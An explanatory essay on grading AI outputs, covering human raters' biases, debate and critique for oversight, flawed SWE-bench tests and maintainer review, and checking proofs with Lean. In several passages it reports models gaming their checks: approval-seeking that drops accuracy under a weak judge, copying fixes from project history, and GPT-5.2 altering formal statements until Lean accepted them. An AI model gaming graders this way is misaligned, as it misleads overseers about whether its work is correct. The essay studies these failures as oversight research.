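Real answers differ in how convincing they are, so the actual change would be less extreme. Still, a larger panel can correct raters' mistakes before training but confirm them afterward. Similarly, a larger comparison test of the GPT-4o update would only have measured more precisely how much users liked it.

When raters share a tendency to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training on their ratings makes the model more likely to produce it. A larger share of the model's wrong answers are then ones that raters approve, so a calibration set collected before training will underestimate the raters' false positive rate.

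Wen's programming task used a training signal designed to resemble the raters' checks. The signal's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. Training therefore rewarded something closer to the raters' approval than to correctness.

### More time and better sources

One remedy is to let raters do more research. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the second, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

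The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, apparently because they took support for any part of it as support for the conclusion. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study, which hints that seeing the model's answer made participants less accurate, but ten people are too few to be sure.

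These results conflict with a 2022 experiment in which people assisted by a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that, on factual questions, people were right less often after longer conversations with the model. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models get better at the questions raters can already answer.

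The kind of help raters get also matters. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model and tested several ways of showing its work to raters. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, search results with relevant quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict gave no significant improvement, because raters did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong.

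Even the quotations stopped helping once the raters had more practice. By then, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences.

The best result came from having the model judge the sentences it was confident about and a majority of raters who had quotations judge the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. It works only if the model's confidence reliably predicts its mistakes.

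### Critiques and debate

A model can also point out possible errors in an answer. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI inserted bugs into programs, so they knew what a reviewer should find. Their model, CriticGPT, caught many more bugs than human contractors did. The contractors knew Python and took a median of 50 minutes, but some lacked the specialist knowledge the task required. Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily improve a rater's verdict, however, and Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

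In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The idea, from 2018, is that a judge who can't find the flaw in a false argument may recognize it once an opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played either both debaters or the adviser.

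| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly moved judges toward the correct answers, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve their scores.

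With models as judges, the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma 3 4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues note that earlier experiments found clearer benefits when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate may have helped there mainly by passing information to the judge.

Debate can also help judges keep correct answers they already hold. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. But one-round debate didn't help raters check facts in Jain and colleagues' study. A comparison of four oversight methods, cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), found that debate worked best but that all four became less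 reliable as the supervised model grew stronger.

### Debate during training

These experiments mostly tested judges on fixed sets of answers or arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate still helps while a model is learning to win the judge's approval. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They hid the correct answers from the judge and used them only to measure the results.

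When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, earning a reward when the judge rejected them. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer in this version. The highest accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without debate and 74.7% with it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on correct answers.

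In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words, but that can leave too little room to explain a real error.

How long the model stayed near its best accuracy matters more than the two-point gain. A developer who has the correct answers can stop training when accuracy peaks. On tasks without them, the developer sees only the judge's approval, which in the version without debate was still rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

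## Code: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

When a model's output is a program, evaluators can run it instead of asking a rater whether it looks right. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, does this to test whether models can fix real problems in popular software.

### How a repair becomes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A developer who wants to resolve the issue submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

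Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then tried to turn each one into a task:

1. They restored the code to its state just before the fix.
2. They added the tests from the pull request and ran them.
3. They applied the rest of the pull request, which contains the actual fix, and ran the tests again.
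4. They kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

This left 2,294 tasks. In each, the model receives the issue text and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It then writes a patch, a file that lists its changes. Evaluators apply the patch and run the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. They also run a median of 51 other tests, which passed before and after the fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch succeeds only if every test passes.

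The model never sees the hidden tests, because a patch can fit the tests that guided it and still be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with patches that had passed tests generated for the repair. Among these patches, 22% of one model's and 33% of another's failed the hidden tests.

A patch doesn't have to resemble the original fix, known as the gold patch, to pass. But the gold patch still affects the result, because the hidden tests come from the same pull request. In 60% of the tasks, only one test checks whether the model has resolved the issue.

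### Why running code seems free of judgment

A test only compares a program's results with the expected ones, so a confident comment or a tidy layout can't affect whether the code passes. Two evaluators who run the same tests in the same environment should also get the same answer.

Even checking whether a patch passes the tests takes some care. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench which found that the software reading the test logs had misread some of them. Correcting this changed the verdicts on 79 patches in one version of the benchmark. In an early experiment on automatic repair, the program being repaired was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped to run the tests used to evaluate it.

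Such faults can be fixed, but it is harder to determine what result a test should expect, which software engineers call the test oracle problem. In SWE-bench, the expected result usually comes from a developer who was checking one particular change and had no reason to consider other ways of making it. Rerunning the tests, or running more of them, doesn't show that their expected results are right.

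*SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen SWE-bench's tests, describes the developers' tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but a wrong one may pass too. But audits have since found many tasks where a correct patch can fail the tests.

### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI knew by 2024 that some SWE-bench tasks were unfair. It had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers commonly reported scores on this set when they released new models.

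By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of them (59.4%).

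The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that is too narrow, meaning it requires a detail of the original fix that the issue doesn't mention. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The original developer wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

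In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behavior not specified in the description. For example, a pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues in one function. The task describes only the third, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing root but failed the tests for the other two issues.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI examined, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark of 500. The engineers didn't examine the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those reliably, so their tests can clearly be passed, though some may be too easy.

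Whether a model passes a flawed test can depend on what was in its training data as well as on whether its fix works. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests for the web framework Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. An equally skilled model that hadn't seen the later version would probably have failed.

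OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### The recommendation and its withdrawal

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark from Scale AI, to prevent these failures. They wrote a list of requirements for each task, based on what the tests check, and where necessary listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. In a task like the pylint one, the model would have been told to write `get_annotation`. People reviewed the tests and removed any that were irrelevant or too broad. The tasks are also bigger, with gold patches averaging 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench.

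On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 731 |
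|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Software engineers, five to a task | 249 | 34.1% |

In a post, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to July 8, 2026.

Where the agents had assigned a type of flaw, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement about what was wrong with a task, not about whether it was broken. It may overstate how well the groups would agree independently, because the engineers formed a first opinion on their own but could read the automated analysis before they chose a label. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any flaws the filter missed.

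Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. If no model could pass the broken 30%, the highest possible score would be 70%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of them. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had also copied the solution from the project's stored history, and a copied fix passes the tests just as an original one would. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June because of this copying, the article reports.

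OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder reports that its coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro in that index and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark, had also criticized Pro. Datacurve's audit found wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. But readers can check many of the flaws by comparing a task's description with its tests.

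### An operator that has to be wrong

One of the Pro tasks comes from Flipt, a tool that companies use to switch a feature on for some users and off for others. According to Flipt's *Concepts*, a company defines a group of users with constraints, each of which can compare a property of the user with a value. The task is to add two operators for constraints, "is one of" and "is not one of", which Flipt added in version 1.31.0.

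The developers made a mistake in the original code. "Is not one of" did the same thing as "is one of". With the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, the operators behave like this:

| User's number | "Is one of" | "Is not one of", correct | "Is not one of", original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | false | true | false |
| 5 | true | false | true |

A company that wanted to hide a feature from customers on plans 4 and 5 would have shown it only to them.

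The hidden tests include the case in the first row. Since 3 isn't on the list, "is not one of" should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. The task's written requirements describe the operator correctly, so a model that follows them fails, while a model that repeats the developers' mistake passes. Flipt's developers later corrected the operator, and their corrected version would also fail this test.

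The benchmark's safeguards couldn't catch this mistake. The test failed before the developers added the operators and passed afterward, as the rules for a valid task require. That check compares the tests with the gold patch, and here both contained the same mistake. Deng and colleagues also ran every test three times to remove unstable ones, but this test gives the same wrong result each time. The human reviewers were looking for tests that were too broad or irrelevant, and this one is neither.

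### Wrong fixes that pass

Tests can also check too little. A Pro task from the forum software NodeBB requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a patch that still makes email mandatory can pass. OpenAI's engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

Wu and colleagues describe PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests on Verified. Running all the developers' available tests, instead of only the selected ones, showed that 68 patches were wrong. The auditors also generated new inputs and compared each patch's behavior with the gold patch's. They found suspicious differences in 260 patches and examined 77 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. A difference from the gold patch is an error only if the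 software was supposed to behave as the gold patch does, and often nobody had specified whether it was.

Adding tests can catch more wrong patches, but it can also reject more correct ones. *SWE-ABS* addresses low coverage by generating tests for the code that a fix affects. It also creates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes further tests to reject them. According to Wu and colleagues, the strengthened tests rejected about 20% of the submissions that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). Before that run, however, they had found that some new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks were too narrow because they were tied to details of the gold patch, and had to revise or remove them.

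### Would maintainers accept the patch?

Maintainers decide whether a patch goes into the software, and they consider more than its output. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with SWE-bench's results. Four maintainers from three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used one model, 18 harder tasks and METR's own reviewers.

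The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they could sometimes have guessed. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as in their normal work, except that METR asked them to ignore missing tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although all 47 had been good enough to merge at the time.

METR used this figure to adjust the models' scores:

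adjusted score = share of patches accepted / share of human fixes accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment, because every human fix passes the tests. METR reports an average gap of 34.9 points between tests and maintainers before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages:

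| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as a good one from a person. It is also based on only 47 fixes. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

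On average, the maintainers rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only finishing touches. Experts also disagree about whether a patch is correct. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62% of them.

Some of the models' rejected patches didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others had poor code quality, such as being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests don't measure code quality, so a maintainer can be right to reject a patch that correctly passed them.

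The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may come from the project's standards or from that person's. METR adds that the models had one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after a review, so the result doesn't show that models can't write acceptable patches. The study's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also well behind current models.

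The choice of grader also affects forecasts. METR estimated the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most of the tasks are similar in length.

### Why METR found so few correct patches that failed

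METR mostly had maintainers review patches that passed the tests, and assumed the maintainers would have rejected any that failed. To check this assumption, it also showed them 31 failing patches from 27 issues. The tests had rejected an acceptable patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the tasks it audited had serious flaws.

Differences between the samples can explain much of the gap. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which raises the share of flawed tasks, as the difficulty filter on Humanity's Last Exam does. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and weren't selected at random. They covered only three projects, and the pylint, SymPy and Django examples come from other projects. With only 27 issues, METR's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 19%.

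The two organizations also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. So METR wouldn't count a task with a narrow test if the patch under review had a real bug, or if the test unfairly rejected a working patch that was too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

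METR's main result doesn't depend on the 3.7% being exact. At the top of that range, where maintainers would have merged 19% of the patches that failed, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

### What the tests leave to the specification

A test suite can show that a program gives certain results for certain inputs, but someone still has to decide which results are right, which inputs matter and which details developers may choose for themselves. A short issue description often leaves these decisions open. Wu and colleagues cite a review of 300 SWE-bench tasks that found 10% of the descriptions lacked information needed for a solution, such as an exact name or message.

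Benchmark designers can write down the missing decisions, as Deng and colleagues did with their requirements. This makes the verdict fairer, but it changes what the benchmark measures, because working out what a vague issue means is part of a developer's job. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, instead uses 113 newly written tasks, with hand-written checks of what a program visibly does, whatever its internal design. The people who write those checks still have to decide what the program should do.

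Even a complete specification doesn't help if the tests contradict it. The Decoder describes a Pro task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalog, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two. Only the people who run the catalog can say which is correct, because running the program shows only how many spaces it produces.

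## Mathematical proofs: human graders and computer checking

An olympiad problem specifies exactly what must be proved, so it leaves less open to interpretation than a short bug description. But a script can't grade a proof by matching it to a reference answer. The grader must follow the whole argument, decide whether each step holds, and give partial credit if the proof fails partway through. Software can also check every step, but only after someone has written the proof in a formal language.

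### People grading proofs in 2025

The US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems, each worth 7 points. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), researchers gave language models the 2025 problems and told them that human judges would grade the proofs, that skipping important steps would lower their scores, and that stating the result wasn't enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and the other models earned less than 5%.

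At the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, the contest's own coordinators graded a Google DeepMind system's written proofs and gave it 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's proofs and reported the same total.

Olympiad graders use a marking scheme that assigns points to the steps of a solution. The first USAMO problem in 2025 concerns the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, and its scheme gives one point for a formula for the digits. Graders still have to decide whether an unusual argument contains an equivalent step and whether a gap is harmless.

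Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how well experts agree. They inserted errors into correct USAMO solutions to produce 48 test cases, and two experts graded each one. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time, and their grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time. The researchers also used a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more:

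weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the grades / average squared gap expected by chance)

A three-point gap therefore counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The experts' weighted kappa was 0.76.

### Model graders in 2026

Ospanov and colleagues had 14 models grade the same solutions. Even with a correct solution and the marking scheme, every model's weighted kappa with the human grades was below 0.70, which the researchers treat as the minimum for automatic grading. Without those aids, the best model reached only 0.53, because it had to work out the mathematics itself before grading.

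They also tried a method that makes a model defend every possible grade from 0 to 7, then judge which defense is fairest. The table compares this with taking the most common of 16 ordinary grades. All the graders had the correct solution and the marking scheme:

| Model grader | Weighted kappa, most common grade | Average error in points, most common grade | Weighted kappa, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
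| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 |

Three of the four models gave scores that were 1.4 to 2.2 points too high out of 7, enough to make a badly flawed proof look half right. These models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and the test was small, with 48 solutions to six problems. Deliberately inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

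The choice of grader can change a score greatly. In *MathNet* (2026), four model graders and a human expert scored answers to 35 olympiad problems. The expert gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 46.8%, while the model graders' scores ranged from 31.4% to 72.2%. Their average, 46.0%, was close to the expert's score because one grader was far too generous and three were too strict. All four model graders, like the expert, scored DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale higher than Claude, but its lead ranged from 24 to 54 points, compared with 38 in the expert's grading.

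### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematics for a computer to check. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, uses odd numbers as an example in his slides, *Lean*. A checked proof that the square of an odd number is odd has these parts:

1. **Definition:** A natural number n is odd if there is a natural number k such that n = 2k + 1.
2. **Statement:** If n is odd, then n × n is odd.
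3. **Proof:** If n = 2k + 1, then n × n = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so 2k² + 2k is the number that the definition requires.
4. **Check:** Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel verifies that each one follows the rules.

To prove that 3 is odd in a computer proof checker, someone can supply a whole number k for which 2k + 1 = 3. The checker's kernel accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. It applies the same check whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however convincing the proof looks. A proof of a statement about all odd numbers covers every one of them, whereas a software test covers only the inputs that someone chose.

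Users still have to trust Lean's logic and the kernel. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) notes that this logic is free of contradictions if and only if standard set theory is still free of them when we also assume that infinitely many very large sets of a certain kind exist. Mathematicians generally accept that Lean's logic is free of contradictions, but they can't prove it within Lean.

Kernels can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about number sequences. He had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it passed only because of a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report, according to their account quoted in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written kernel didn't have this bug. But according to release notes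 from Lean (2026), a proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two kernels at once, as Kumar demonstrated.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them and proved that it accepts no contradictions, assuming set theory has none. Lean's original kernel checked that proof, so the new kernel's guarantee depends partly on the old kernel.

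### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 in the natural numbers, because they can't be negative. The statement "(n − 1) + 1 = n" therefore fails for n = 0, where the left side is 1. For integers, 0 − 1 is −1 and the statement always holds. Both versions are valid Lean, and only someone who knows which numbers the author had in mind can choose between them.

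*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses this kind of subtraction to build a deliberately misleading "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper's formal statement in effect requires only that subtracting the target from the sum of two primes gives zero, not that the primes add up to the target. For the target 20, the primes 3 and 3 qualify because 6 − 20 = 0 in this arithmetic. The same pair qualifies for every even number from 6 upward. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof because the statement as written is true.

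A mistake that makes a statement false is less dangerous, because nobody can then finish the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it does not exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows both kinds of mistake using one theorem, which says that a continuous function on a suitable nonempty set has a highest point. Leaving out "nonempty" makes the theorem false. Reversing the order of two phrases makes it say that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself.

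### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that Lean accepted as well formed. Two model graders rejected 67 of these as unfaithful, and a majority of three human reviewers agreed in 54 cases, so at least 27% of the well-formed translations were wrong.

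One of the statements is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The unstated assumption is that every matrix in the set has an inverse. But Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. So in the agent's version, a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity.

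Error messages from Lean helped GPT-5.2 produce more well-formed translations, but the graders rejected a larger share of them. Without any tools, the model produced 54 well-formed translations, and the graders rejected nine. With error messages alone, it produced 203, and they rejected 76. The model often revised a statement until Lean accepted it, without keeping the original meaning, so some mistakes no longer triggered an error.

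Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced well-formed translations for about 95% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only grader, rejected 54 of their translations, but a review by two newer models found real errors in only four. As with the wrong answer keys on Humanity's Last Exam, the grader's mistakes account for a larger share of the failures as models improve. A grader that wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and misses 10% of unfaithful ones would be right in 79% of its rejections when 30% of translations are unfaithful, but in only 8% when 1% are.

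The four errors don't give an overall error rate for the new models, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work.

People also make mistakes when they translate theorems into formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal. Models then audited the translations and found errors in 11, which the researchers confirmed and corrected. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

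*M2F* (2026), a system for translating whole textbooks, relies on human reviewers to decide whether a statement is faithful, because model reviewers may share the translator's mistakes. That is a good reason not to rely on models alone, but human reviewers missed all 11 errors in the *Annals* set.

### When the checked proof differs from the written one

Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument on paper. *LeanSide* (2026) tests a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged 2% of the translations unfaithful when the student's step was correct, and about 19% when it was incorrect. A common cause was that Lean couldn't process a student's mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, so the system silently fixed it. A teacher who looked only at Lean's result would give credit for a step the student got wrong.

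In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a similar complaint about OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A Lean proof of the right statement is enough to establish the theorem even if the two proofs differ, but mathematicians who study the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked each of its steps.

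### What people judged in autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but readers can easily assume that a theorem that comes with Lean code has been checked in Lean.

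Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar audit of a small website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

The October release included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation came with a Lean proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

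For such a theorem, people have to check how the formal statement defines a step of computation. If one step could multiply numbers of any length, a program could encode a huge search in a few enormous numbers, and the theorem would hardly apply to real computers. In this case, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so others could confirm the result without relying on OpenAI's definitions.

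OpenAI also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day. A reader has to confirm that the formal definitions measure a wave's size and smoothness as the conjecture requires.

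The best record of this kind of checking comes from OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to five outside experts, including Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the prize problem that the proof partly solves. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

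The committee concentrated first on the Lean version. Its members say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal and written versions agreed.

Douglas and colleagues found a problem that the kernel couldn't have detected. The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI's construction was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them, so the proof had been right all along.

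### Importance and credit

The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. Lean can list the axioms and formal theorems a proof uses, but that list doesn't show who first had an idea or which papers influenced a model, so the five experts had to compare the proof with the literature.

They withheld the material while they checked it, and other researchers objected. On November 25 they released everything they still had, marked as unassessed, and asked the physics community to decide how long such reviews may delay publication.

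People also decide which theorems matter. The local smoothing proof is important partly because it implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Lean can verify that implication, but its kernel would also accept a valid proof of an unimportant new theorem about odd numbers. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the Navier–Stokes result a milestone, both because the problem is important and because people and AI models had worked on it together.

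### How much work is left for a rater

Once people have agreed on a formal statement, Lean comes closer than any other grader to working without a human rater. Lean runs a leaderboard for AI systems where a solution only has to be correct and pass an automatic comparison with the assigned problem. Similarly, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements by October 2, 2026, and no mathematician had to grade the proofs, although people had translated and corrected the statements beforehand. One careful review of a statement can serve for any number of proof attempts, whereas an olympiad grader has to read every attempt.

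How much people have to review depends on the theorem:

| Theorem | Lean code that fixes its meaning, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | one line |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | more than 10,000 lines |

Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the ideal case for computer checking. Anthropic reports that Claude agents formalized a proof in 11 days, and that people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Anyone who knows Lean can read that line, and a large enough computer can check the 13 million lines of proof without human help. A mathematician Anthropic asked to look at the code ran out of memory on his own machine, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores.

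Longer statements require people to do much of the work that Lean was supposed to save. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) reports on a proof that combines two large Lean libraries. Someone has to judge whether the definitions mean what mathematicians intend, and judge again when the libraries change. This review takes a lot of work, but if nobody does it, later theorems rest on unexamined definitions.

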